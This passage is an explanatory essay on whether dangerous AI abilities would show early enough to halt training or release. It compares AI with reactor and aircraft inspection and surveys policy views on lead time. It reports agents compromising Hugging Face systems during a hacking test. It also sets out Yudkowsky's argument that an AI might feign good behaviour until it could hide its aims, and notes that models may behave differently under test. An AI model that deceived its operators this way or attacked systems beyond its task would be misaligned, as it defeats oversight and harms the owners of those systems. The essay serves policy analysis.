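# Whether dangerous AI capabilities would show early enough to halt training or release, compared with reactors and aircraft

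## What lead time is and where a halt could fall

Lead time is the interval between the first usable sign of a danger and the harm it would cause. Safety regulators rely on it, since an inspector who finds a crack in a cooling pipe must act before the pipe fails. With artificial intelligence, the danger is often an ability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, that a model picks up during training. The question is whether that ability would show early enough for someone to stop the model's training, use or release. AI is usually compared with nuclear reactors and aircraft, whose inspectors are commonly thought to have the easier job. Cracks and corrosion build up over years, while an AI model can gain an ability between two tests and reach users around the world on its release day.

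Whether a given lead time is long enough depends on how fast people can act. Response time is the time they need to notice the sign, decide what to do about it and carry out the halt:

lead time = time of harm − time of first usable sign

response time = time to notice + time to decide + time to stop

A halt succeeds only if lead time exceeds response time.

Suppose a model gives the first usable sign of danger 40 days before the harm. Testers need 10 days to notice the sign, a regulator needs 20 to decide, and the developer needs 5 to shut the model down on all its machines. The halt then comes after 35 days, 5 days before the harm. A delay at any step can use up those 5 days. If the testers have a backlog and take 16 days, the total is 41 and the halt comes a day too late. If the developer's lawyers win an extra week for comment, the decision takes 27 days and the total is 42. If engineers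 discover forgotten copies on a partner's servers and need 11 days to stop them all, the total is again 41. Small delays can also add up to a late halt, since losing two days at each of the three steps would bring the total to 41 as well.

A sign is "usable" once a competent person who looked would have grounds to act, whether or not anyone has looked. Suppose a model can write working attack software in March, but its developer first tests for that in May. The lead time starts in March, and the two-month delay counts as slow noticing, which more frequent testing would reduce. If no available test could have found the ability before May, the lead time starts in May, and testing earlier would not have helped. In a real case, nobody knows the date of harm in advance, so a regulator who asks for one more week of evidence can't tell whether the harm will happen before the week is over.

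### The life of an AI model

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that governing the most capable models requires intervention during development, at deployment and after deployment. But development has several steps, and a halt means something different at each.

During planning, the developer chooses the data, the training method and the number of chips. There is no new model to test yet, so any sign of danger has to come from older models or from forecasts. A regulator could still refuse to let training start without a satisfactory risk assessment. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed mandatory assessments before training, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its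 next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. He said no incident prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A halt at this stage therefore doesn't require a sign of danger from the new model.

However, outsiders can hardly check such a halt. A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The post accepted that something in the schedule had moved, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A regulator that wanted to impose a halt at this point would need its own access to the company's schedule.

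Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large amount of data, mostly by predicting the next fragment of text. The research organisation Epoch AI lists 95 days of training for OpenAI's GPT-4, 100 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3. In a separate analysis of 38 large language models, Epoch AI estimated that training time at the frontier has grown by about 40% a year since 2020. Much of that growth seems to have come early. GPT-3 took 15 days in 2020 and Google's PaLM took 64 in 2022, while the four models above, published between March 2023 and February 2025, each took about three months. Three months is the best-documented figure, but the newest model on the list dates from July 2025, and runs in 2026 may well have been longer.

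Economics limits how long a training run should last. Chips and methods keep improving, so beyond some length, a developer who wants the best model by a given date does better to start later with better tools. In a simple model, a run of T years yields computation in proportion to T, but starting T years early multiplies the result by e^(−gT), where g is the yearly rate of improvement. The product T·e^(−gT) is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI's median estimates have algorithms improving 3-fold a year and the computing power that a dollar buys growing 1.35-fold. That gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and a best length of 0.71 years. This matches Epoch AI's median of 8.6 months, which has a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the estimated trend, training times would reach this limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

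So pretraining gives a regulator months to act, and probably never years. The 35-day response in the invented case would take up more than a third of a 95-day run. Epoch AI notes that developers who reach the ceiling could add chips instead of days. If the same learning then takes less time, more of it will happen in each week between tests.

During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at that moment. Testers can run them whether training continues or stops, and a regulator could require a test at any checkpoint. If tests happen every 14 days, an ability that appears the day after a test goes unseen for 13 days. Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, proposed testing more often as the model nears the level of the best existing one, and stopping the run automatically if a jump appears. He also suggested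 that developers first try any new method or dataset with a small amount of computing, then pause and compare the result with earlier models. His automatic stop would remove most of the deciding time from the inequality, because people would have agreed beforehand on what should trigger it.

A dangerous ability may first appear in post-training, even if tests at the end of pretraining found nothing. Post-training shapes the model's behaviour and skills, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A regulator who tested only pretraining checkpoints would miss abilities that emerged later.

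OpenAI halted work at this stage in the summer of 2026, after agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during one of OpenAI's hacking tests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some frontier training for two weeks, resumed smaller work under stricter controls, and kept a large reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Because harm can occur during testing, as it did here, the release date is sometimes the wrong endpoint for measuring lead time.

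The larger runs on hold were for future versions of Astra, a model OpenAI was then preparing to release. The stages of one model overlap with those of the next, so an order blocking a release does not by itself stop the training of the successor.

Internal use begins when a developer starts using a new model in its own business, before outsiders have access. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for Astra, where alignment means how well a model's conduct matches what people intend. The start of internal use is therefore a hold point, a stage that nobody may pass without approval, though here OpenAI itself gives the approval. A regulator could require its own consent at the same point, or impose a waiting period on some uses.

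The length of internal use varies by model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* puts the internal rollout "weeks before launch". Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to internal use on 24 February 2026 and published the model's *System Card* (2026) six weeks later, on 7 April. These are the companies' own accounts, but they fit Epoch AI's observation that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a public announcement.

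Outside testers usually get only part of that interval. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by miclchen, lists testing windows from four weeks before release for GPT-5 in August 2025 to three working days for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had the three-day window. The European Union's code of practice for such models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The compiler used an AI model for the research and checked only some entries, and many companies disclose no dates, so the figures are a rough guide. Even so, a three-day window is shorter than the 10 days for noticing in the invented case, which do not include time for deciding.

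In the next stage, limited access, the developer lets a small group of outsiders use the model and can still withdraw their access. Here a regulator could forbid wider access, or allow it only for a version with some abilities blocked. Astra passed through this stage quickly. On 7 August, OpenAI said it would slow the model's development and add testing because of its possible hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. It released the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with paying users and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the most powerful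 hacking functions to a small group of testers.

The release came 27 days after the August announcement. A regulator that began the invented 35-day schedule at the announcement would have completed its halt on 11 September, eight days too late to prevent the release. Release isn't the same as harm, and OpenAI had spent the interval strengthening its safeguards. The dates show only how little time an outside regulator would have had to act if it had relied on the first public notice.

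Anthropic kept Mythos Preview at this stage for much longer, with distribution strictly limited from early April, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the model's successors. In June Anthropic released the next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was for a few trusted partners, with those safeguards lifted. The difference between two months at one company and days at another suggests that companies largely choose how long to limit access, and a rule could change that.

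General release opens the model to the public or to any paying customer. A regulator can still order the developer to restrict the model or switch it off if it runs on machines the developer controls. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters, and no order can recall the copies. Danger can also first appear at this late stage, because users find new ways of getting more out of a model. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments when that happens.

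### The life of a reactor and of an aircraft type

A power reactor takes years to build, and the regulator can examine the design and the workmanship before any fuel is on site. Fuel loading is the clearest hold point because a reactor without fuel cannot melt down, so a halt before then costs little except money. After loading the fuel, the operators start a chain reaction at very low power and raise the output in steps, testing as they go. Either they or the regulator can stop the increase. The reactor then operates for decades. In the United States the first licence runs for up to 40 years, and owners can apply to extend it. Throughout, inspectors return at intervals that depend on how fast damage grows, and the regulator can order a shutdown or refuse a restart. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps giving off heat and needs cooling long afterwards.

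An aircraft manufacturer tests a new design on the ground and in flight, and the aviation authority can withhold the type certificate, its approval of the design, until the results satisfy it. The manufacturer then delivers the aircraft gradually, so the number of people at risk from a hidden fault grows over years, whereas a general release can give an AI model millions of users within days. The authority can stop deliveries while the fleet is still small. Later, over decades of service, it can order inspections and repairs by a deadline, or ground every aircraft of the type until engineers have dealt with the fault. Once ordered, a grounding takes hours, because aircraft already in the air only have to land and stay where they are.

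## Four views on whether the warning would come in time

A reactor or an aircraft type can be halted quickly, so most of the response time goes to finding the warning sign and agreeing on what it means. People disagree about whether there would be time to do the same with AI, and their arguments support four answers. The warning might come too late, or it might come early enough because progress is gradual. The usual contrast with AI might give reactor and aircraft inspectors too much credit. Finally, the time available might depend mainly on the rules a government sets. Few of the writers who hold these views set out to answer this exact question, and most would accept only some of the premises listed under their view.

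### The warning would come too late

1. A model can gain a dangerous ability that nobody predicted, and testers cannot try everything it might be able to do.
2. Its developer may be using the model, or making the decisions that matter most, long before outsiders see it.
3. Once a model is out, its abilities can spread to people whom no regulator controls.
4. Even when there are signs of danger, people will disagree about what they mean until very late.

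Conclusion: a regulator who waits for a clear warning will probably act too late.

The claims about unpredicted abilities and rapid spread come from Anderljung and colleagues. They accept that a model's overall error rate has tended to fall smoothly as developers add computing power and data. They worry because particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to improve suddenly, though they note that other researchers dispute this. Overall performance could improve smoothly even if individual skills jump. If a developer averages a model's scores on 100 skills, one skill that rises from 0 to 80 moves the average by less than a point, and someone watching only the average would miss it.

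Testing each skill separately would help, but a general-purpose model can attempt too many tasks for anyone to test them all. Its abilities can also grow after release, as users train it further on specialised data, give it tools such as a search engine, or find that it does better when told to reason step by step. Anderljung and colleagues quote Amodei himself as saying that a developer has to release a model to a million people to discover some of what it can do. The first usable sign of such abilities comes after release, so more testing beforehand would not give an earlier warning.

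By then the model may be hard to contain. Training one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, when they wrote, but running it cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. Thieves might also steal a model before its release. But how quickly abilities spread varies a great deal. In their examples, people could use Nvidia's face-generating program as soon as the company published it openly, while outside researchers needed about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

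Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, is more concerned with what happens inside the company. In *Send them in* (2026), he says he has always favoured letting governments improvise, reacting to each new model as it arrives. That requires some time between surprises, and he thinks the US government is running out of it. He points out that about a week after GPT-6 Astra reached new users, OpenAI revealed that it was already using a better model internally for mathematics. In his view, many of the worst risks come from decisions such as how to set up a training run, so the critical moment for government "might arise long before deployment". He also fears that a government left behind will be unable to intervene selectively and will have to choose between letting everything go ahead and shutting everything down.

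People may also fail to act on a sign they can plainly see. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky attributes this to the fear of looking foolish in front of others. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone who hears it knows at once that leaving is acceptable.

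Yudkowsky argues that there will be no clear alarm before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual ability. There will be warning signs, but people will always be able to explain them away. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that chess was easier than they had thought, and a sceptic can say the same about any later achievement. Expertise doesn't help much either. In 1901, two years before he helped build the first aeroplane, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks that a technology feels equally remote to most people whether it is fifty years away or two.

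He tried this out on a panel of well-known AI researchers who agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers. One said that programs scoring 50 or 60% on one type of language puzzle would not reach 80 or 90%. A few months later, scores on those puzzles rose sharply but stayed below 80%.

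Some of his evidence is weak. In a survey of 352 researchers, one group's combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do every occupation within 121 years, while a group that answered a slightly different question, about every task, said 44 years. He takes the gap to show that the respondents had no real basis for a number. But commenters on the essay pointed out that the first group had already answered questions about individual occupations, which may have pushed its final answer later. He also chose the stories about Wright and Fermi because the experts were wrong, so they don't show how often experts are right. And a regulator may not need agreement on whether AGI is near. It is easier to agree on whether a given model can break into a given computer network.

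The two halves of this view need different remedies. When abilities appear without notice, the lead time is short, but more frequent or better tests might lengthen it. Better tests will do little to shorten the long response time that results when people argue over every sign, unless people have agreed beforehand what result will trigger a halt. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that we respond to fire alarms largely because of childhood drills, so people might learn to respond to an AI milestone, even a somewhat arbitrary one.

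None of these writers concludes that regulation is hopeless. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to avoid large jumps in ability between model generations, Leicht wants outside evaluators working inside the companies, and Yudkowsky wanted people to work on safety straight away instead of waiting for a signal.

### The warning would come in time

1. Before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build one that is slightly less powerful.
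2. The less powerful one will already have large effects that everyone can see.
3. A new ability does harm on a large scale only after people and organisations have taken it up, which is slow.
4. Those who see the early effects will have both reason and time to act.

Conclusion: the first usable sign will come long enough before the worst harm for a halt to succeed.

The first two premises come from *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that it is usually easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so the worse version tends to come first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would still be very valuable to businesses and armies, and would therefore transform the economy and the balance of military power before the extremely capable one existed.

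"Takeoff" here means the period in which AI goes from being useful to transforming the world. Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be hard to overlook, and it would give people several years of notice before the fastest growth began.

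A different school holds that AI will be adopted slowly enough to leave time to stop if something goes wrong. Its best-known defenders are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). For example, a model that could mismanage a power grid can't do so until a grid company connects it to the controls, and the company would first need trials, contracts and probably official permission. If something went wrong in the trials, there would be time to stop.

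Slow adoption, however, protects less against deliberate misuse than against accidents in ordinary use. If a model is good at breaking into computer networks, a criminal can use it the day it becomes available, whether or not any hospital or bank has adopted AI. Slow adoption also protects less against agents that attack systems during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

The two schools are also in some tension. Christiano expects weaker AI to have large effects early, and those effects are the warning. If adoption is slow, many of them will be slow too, and a model might become dangerous in a laboratory while the economy still looked normal. Someone who relies on slow adoption therefore needs the warning to come from tests of the model, because economic statistics would lag.

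In the transcript published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky responds to *Takeoff speeds*. He accepts that weaker versions of a technology come first, but denies that they give much notice. The first nuclear reactor was already close to sustaining a chain reaction an hour before it could do so. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but the prototypes didn't simply fly 80% slower. Similarly, an AI with 95% of the necessary technology might have far less than 95% of the effect. He expected economic growth to stay near its normal rate until a sudden catastrophe.

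Yudkowsky adds that a weaker AI might have a reason to give no sign of danger. An AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators, but expected them to catch the rest, would do better to behave well until it could hide everything. The operators might then conclude that it was safe. He also doubts that governments hurry even when a danger is visible. His example is the Covid pandemic, which came in fairly predictable waves while, in his view, the US drug regulator kept to its leisurely pace.

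Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is about what the difference between chimpanzees and humans shows. Their brains are very similar, but only humans build nuclear plants. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a small change in design can bring many abilities at once. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for that kind of usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make their models useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky answers that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change must still have produced those abilities, and AI researchers could come across something like it.

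Both men agree that a slightly weaker version will come first, but a regulator needs to know whether it will come two hours or two years earlier. Christiano's definition can't settle that for any particular danger, because it measures the whole economy. The economy could take four years to double while AI's skill at attacking networks went from harmless to dangerous in a month.

### The contrast flatters reactors and aircraft

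1. Slow damage gives an inspector time only if somebody finds it.
2. Inspectors of reactors and aircraft have often failed to find damage that had been growing for years.
3. When they failed, margins that the designers had built in beforehand often prevented the harm.
4. AI models have no comparable margins.

Early warning contributes less to the safety of reactors and aircraft than people suppose, so the speed of AI progress is only part of what makes AI different.

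No well-known text sets out this whole view. People who recommend nuclear or banking supervision as a model for AI do argue that inspections at fixed dates can miss trouble that develops quickly, and that AI has no agreed safety measure comparable to core damage frequency, which estimates how often a reactor of a given design would suffer serious fuel damage. But nobody seems to have said outright that inspectors often missed slow damage, that margins did more for safety than warnings, or that the usual contrast with AI therefore makes reactors and aircraft look better than they are. Those parts of the argument are a reconstruction, and they depend on whether the accident histories support them.

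A hypothetical pipe illustrates the reasoning about margins. Its wall is 20 millimetres thick and loses 1 millimetre a year to corrosion. The pipe will burst if the wall gets thinner than 12 millimetres, so it lasts eight years. If inspectors come every two years, they have three chances to find the corrosion before the eighth year, in years two, four and six. If each inspection independently has a 50% chance of finding it, the chance that all three miss it is one in eight. If the wall were only 15 millimetres thick, the pipe would last three years, and the inspectors would have one chance to find the corrosion, with a 50% chance of missing it.

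Corrosion is equally slow in both pipes. The extra 5 millimetres make the difference:

lead time = margin ÷ speed at which the damage uses it up

This holds if the damage is detectable from the start. If the inspectors' instrument can't detect that kind of corrosion, three visits are no better than one, and only the thickness of the wall keeps the water in.

A developer can imitate part of this with a warning threshold, a level of ability set below the danger threshold. Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 80 on some test and the warning threshold is 60. If scores rise by 2 points a week, the warning comes ten weeks ahead. If they rise by 10 points a week, it comes two weeks ahead. The developer can lengthen the notice by lowering the warning threshold, just as an engineer can specify a thicker wall. But a warning threshold helps only if somebody runs the test and acts on the result,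 while a wall holds back water without anyone monitoring it. The closer equivalent of a thick wall would be safeguards that still worked if the model turned out more capable than its testers believed.

Supporters of this view can also point out that regulators don't rely on danger developing slowly. The US nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants, even though much of the damage there takes years to build up. Banks have nothing like a slowly growing crack, and their condition can worsen very quickly. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Constant access only partly makes up for a short warning time, because even a team of that size has to rely on the company to select and summarise much of what it sees.

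The weak point of the argument is the word "often". Accident investigations reveal signs that people missed, but hardly anyone hears about it when an inspector finds a crack and a mechanic repairs it. Even a long list of failures therefore can't show what share of the damage inspectors caught in time. Margins and inspections also work together, since the thick pipe was safer partly because inspectors had more visits in which to find damage. If inspectors usually found the damage in time, the ordinary contrast with AI would be mostly right.

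### Rules can create the time

1. How dangerous AI becomes depends on choices made by the people who build and govern it.
2. AI now helps to build its successors, so progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it.
3. Rules can slow the most dangerous steps and let outsiders check what companies are doing.
4. Developers can use the time gained to make later models safer.

Conclusion: governments should create lead time by law, whatever amount of it they would otherwise have had.

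Amodei (2026) made most of this case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones, which then do the same. He said this had made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, with greater abilities and no better intentions, could take over the entire internet.

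He also explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because he thought nobody could have made good use of the delay. The models of that time couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

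That would be a large slowdown. If the critical level is roughly the one he expects in 6 to 12 months, adding one or two years would cut progress to between a fifth of the expected speed (6 months of progress taking 30) and half of it (12 months taking 24). He may have had a later and higher level in mind, which would make the slowdown smaller.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) named five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the pacing would include "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei still rejects a general pause, which he says would be infeasible,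 and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Among rules of this kind, waiting periods postpone the harm, embedded evaluators may see the first usable sign earlier, and thresholds agreed in advance shorten the response by cutting the time needed to decide. In the invented case described earlier, the lead time was 40 days and a backlog of tests had stretched the response to 41. A 14-day ban on the use that leads to the harm would raise the lead time to 54 days, and the halt would succeed with 13 days to spare. If the harm came by another route, such as a test that went wrong, the ban would add no lead time.

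Two weeks might be enough to stop one model if testers and regulators were ready, but Amodei speaks of needing years to learn how to make models safe.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's offer falls far short. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is. Häggström's advice is to stop the car. After the September essay, he described Amodei's plan as slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but after reading about the 14 days, he wrote that he should have said 85.

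The metaphor assumes that nobody can see the edge before reaching it. If tests do give some warning, slowing down helps more than Häggström allows, because a slower car travels less far while the driver reacts. If they give none, slowing down only delays the fall, unless someone uses the extra time to find a way to see the edge in advance. Amodei's case depends heavily on someone doing so.

Competition also limits how much time one company can gain by waiting. According to WPXI, Amodei said US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If one company waited a year on its own, a rival could build the same thing in the meantime. His plan therefore moves from voluntary steps to coordination between companies and then between governments.

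### Where the views part

The four views differ on five questions, and no single answer settles whether the warning would come in time. Even if abilities jumped, for instance, a regulator could still have time to act if harm occurred only after release.

1. Do abilities jump? Anderljung and colleagues think that some might, and Christiano expects usefulness to grow fairly steadily. The answer partly depends on how often anyone looks. An ability that takes six weeks to develop will seem like a jump to someone who tests every two months. A regulator needs to know how long particular dangerous skills take to go from harmless to dangerous, and a smooth overall average doesn't show that.

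2. Do tests see them? Gradual growth is no help if the test can't register it, as with the corrosion that the inspectors' instrument couldn't detect. Testers may not think of the right task, users may find better ways of drawing out an ability later, and a model may behave differently under test. If tests are reliable, however, even quite fast progress could leave enough notice.

3. Does harm wait for release? The argument from slow adoption works best if it does, and release would then be a natural hold point. Leicht and Amodei both think that serious danger can arise while a model is still inside the company. If they are right, a regulator who first sees a model shortly before release may have missed the time when a halt was most useful.

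4. Can anyone undo a release? If a developer can withdraw a model completely, a sign that appears afterwards may still be early enough to prevent most of the harm. If copies are already beyond reach, the last chance to halt comes before release, and everything depends on what testers can find by then.

5. Can rules add enough time? Amodei believes that they can, and Häggström regards what Anthropic has offered so far as close to nothing. What counts as enough depends on the response time, so a 14-day rule might be ample for a regulator who can act in a week and useless to one who needs three months. It also depends on whether rival companies and countries have to obey the same rule.

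## How slow damage gives reactor and aircraft inspectors time

Metal can break under a load that it has carried safely thousands of times, because repeated stress starts small cracks and lengthens them. Engineers call this fatigue, and it is why a paper clip survives one bend but snaps after several more. An airliner's fuselage stretches under cabin pressure on each climb and relaxes on each descent. A crack at a rivet hole grows slightly with every flight, so its length depends largely on the number of flights, which airlines record. Engineers can reproduce the process in a laboratory and estimate how many flights remain before a crack becomes dangerous.

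Aircraft damage develops slowly partly by design, and inspectors have some of their lead time because a regulator demanded it. *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recommends materials and stress levels that keep cracks growing slowly, features that stop cracks from spreading, and structures in which one part can carry the load if another breaks. Manufacturers may use other methods if the FAA accepts them, but they have to show that inspections or other measures will prevent a catastrophic failure.

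### From a detectable crack to a dangerous one

Damage tolerance is the ability of a damaged structure to keep the strength it needs for a further period of use. Engineers start by assuming that every critical location already contains a crack, according to AFGROW's *Damage Size Characterizations*, part of a handbook on the method. They then work through five steps:

1. They identify the parts whose failure could destroy the aircraft, such as the main beams of the wing or the frames around the doors.
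2. For each part they choose an inspection method and establish the smallest crack it can reliably detect.
3. They work out the critical size, at which the part would break under the heaviest loads that the regulations require it to bear. Most flights never come near those loads, so a part with a critical crack might still survive an ordinary day.
4. They calculate or test how many flights a crack takes to grow from the detectable size to the critical size.
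5. They divide that number by a safety factor to get the interval between inspections.

A companion guide, *Fatigue Management Programs for In-Service Issues* (FAA, 2011), sets the factor for this division at 2 or more, so inspectors get at least two chances to find the crack.

In an invented example, inspectors can detect a crack in a wing panel once it is 2 millimetres long, and the panel could fail once the crack reaches 32 millimetres. The crack doubles in length every 3,000 flights. It grows from 2 millimetres to 4, 8, 16 and finally 32, which is four doublings:

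lead time = 4 × 3,000 = 12,000 flights

An airliner that makes six short flights a day needs about five and a half years to fly that many. With a safety factor of 3, inspectors look every 4,000 flights, or roughly every 22 months, and have three chances. Suppose that each inspection has a 90% chance of finding the crack, and that a miss at one inspection doesn't make a miss at the next any likelier:

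chance of finding the crack = 1 − (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 99.9%

Inspectors would miss one such crack in a thousand. With the FAA's minimum factor of 2, they would look every 6,000 flights and miss one in a hundred.

A constant 90% chance of detection is a simplification, since longer cracks are easier to find. If the crack becomes detectable just after an inspection, it will be about 5 millimetres long at the next one, 13 at the one after that and almost 32 at the last. In that case the last inspection comes only just in time, so an airline that inspects a hundred flights late misses this last chance to find the crack, and the share of missed cracks rises tenfold.

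When inspectors find a crack, the halt takes almost no time because the aircraft is already in a hangar, where it stays until mechanics have repaired it. Nobody has to argue about what the crack means, because the maintenance instructions already cover it. In the hypothetical AI case at the start, by contrast, deciding took 20 of the 35 days.

### What shortens the warning

If the crack doubled every 1,000 flights, the lead time would shrink to 4,000 flights. Inspectors on the same schedule would have one chance to find each crack, and they would miss one in ten. Growth three times as fast produces a hundred times as many misses, so the safety of the schedule depends heavily on estimating the growth rate correctly.

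Specialists still disagree about how to set inspection intervals when several cracks form close together and affect each other's growth. ARAC (2023), a committee that advises the FAA on its rules, published a working group's report on the problem. Nearby cracks can shorten the time to failure, which can make inspections ineffective if the schedule doesn't allow for it. The group split six to six over whether the guidance should specify when engineers must take this into account. All four airlines in the group wanted it to, as did the regulators, who had no vote. Airbus and Boeing were among the manufacturers that opposed the change, arguing that each company should judge from its own knowledge of its design. Inspection intervals therefore still depend partly on the manufacturer's judgement, even after decades of experience.

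Slow crack growth helps only if inspectors can examine the part. The FAA wants manufacturers to make every reasonable effort to keep parts accessible, but it accepts that designing for damage tolerance may be impracticable for some, such as landing gear. The manufacturer can then give the part a fixed "safe life". It tests the part under repeated loads and divides the life it measures by a factor that normally starts at 3. If a part lasts 60,000 simulated landings and the factor is 3, airlines replace it after 20,000 landings, whether or not anyone has seen a crack.

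In practice, repeated inspections can all miss the same kind of damage, as they did with the corroding pipe. According to the FAA, instruments readily detect one pattern of cracks growing from the fastener holes in a fuselage, but not cracks in the same row of fasteners that grow in the outer surface and between the holes, so airlines have to modify the structure instead. If one crack in 20 were of a kind that the chosen instrument can't detect, the 99.9% in the wing panel example would fall to just under 95%.

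Inspectors face a similar difficulty when many small cracks appear at once. The holes along a row of rivets bear similar stresses and age at about the same rate. Each crack may be too small for normal methods to detect reliably, but together they can leave the fuselage too weak. The FAA calls this widespread fatigue damage and considers it certain in any aircraft that flies long enough without intervention.

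The best-known case is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 whose upper fuselage separated along a line of rivets in flight on 28 April 1988. The Flight Safety Foundation (2011) reports that many people regard the accident as the defining event behind later programmes for ageing aircraft. The damage had developed slowly enough for the airline to find it. According to the Foundation, US accident investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to detect the fatigue damage and the failed bonding between layers of skin.

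The FAA long accepted that airlines could manage fatigue by inspection alone, but it then revised its rule to require full-scale testing for widespread damage (FAA, 1998). Manufacturers now put a complete structure, or a large part of one, through simulated flights until they know how it ages. They must also set a limit on flights or flying hours, which no aircraft of the type may exceed without new evidence. If the test is unfinished when the type enters service, no aircraft may exceed half the number of flights simulated so far. For example, after 40,000 simulated flights, each aircraft may fly up to 20,000.

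The FAA's method also sets an earlier deadline when inspectors are less likely to detect damage, rather than waiting for stronger evidence. Suppose tests show that widespread damage develops after 90,000 flights on average. If inspections can detect the damage, they begin at 30,000 flights, and airlines replace or strengthen the structure by 45,000. If inspections can't, airlines must do that work by 30,000.

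A second part that can take over the load lengthens the warning. In the wing panel example, suppose another panel could hold for 6,000 flights after the first one broke. The warning then lasts 18,000 flights in total, and a safety factor of 3 allows an inspection every 6,000. But the second panel has been ageing too, so the later the first one breaks, the less time the second will last. The manufacturer therefore has to shorten the interval as the aircraft gets older.

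Some damage happens without warning. Pieces of a disintegrating engine, for example, can instantly cut through a wing. For such cases the FAA requires the remaining structure to be strong enough to complete the flight. This supports the view that safety margins provide some of the protection usually attributed to early warning, although most of the FAA's calculations use both.

### Pipes that leak before they break

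The main pipes of a water-cooled reactor carry very hot water under high pressure. If one snapped, its free end could whip round and damage nearby equipment. Engineers therefore try to show that a pipe would leak noticeably long before it could snap, an argument they call "leak before break". In a suitable pipe, a crack grows mainly through the wall, so water starts to escape while the crack is still short. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began accepting this argument for large, high-quality pipes in the mid-1980s, according to *Development of Technical Basis for Leak-Before-Break Evaluation Procedures* (Scott, Olson and Wilkowski, 2002).

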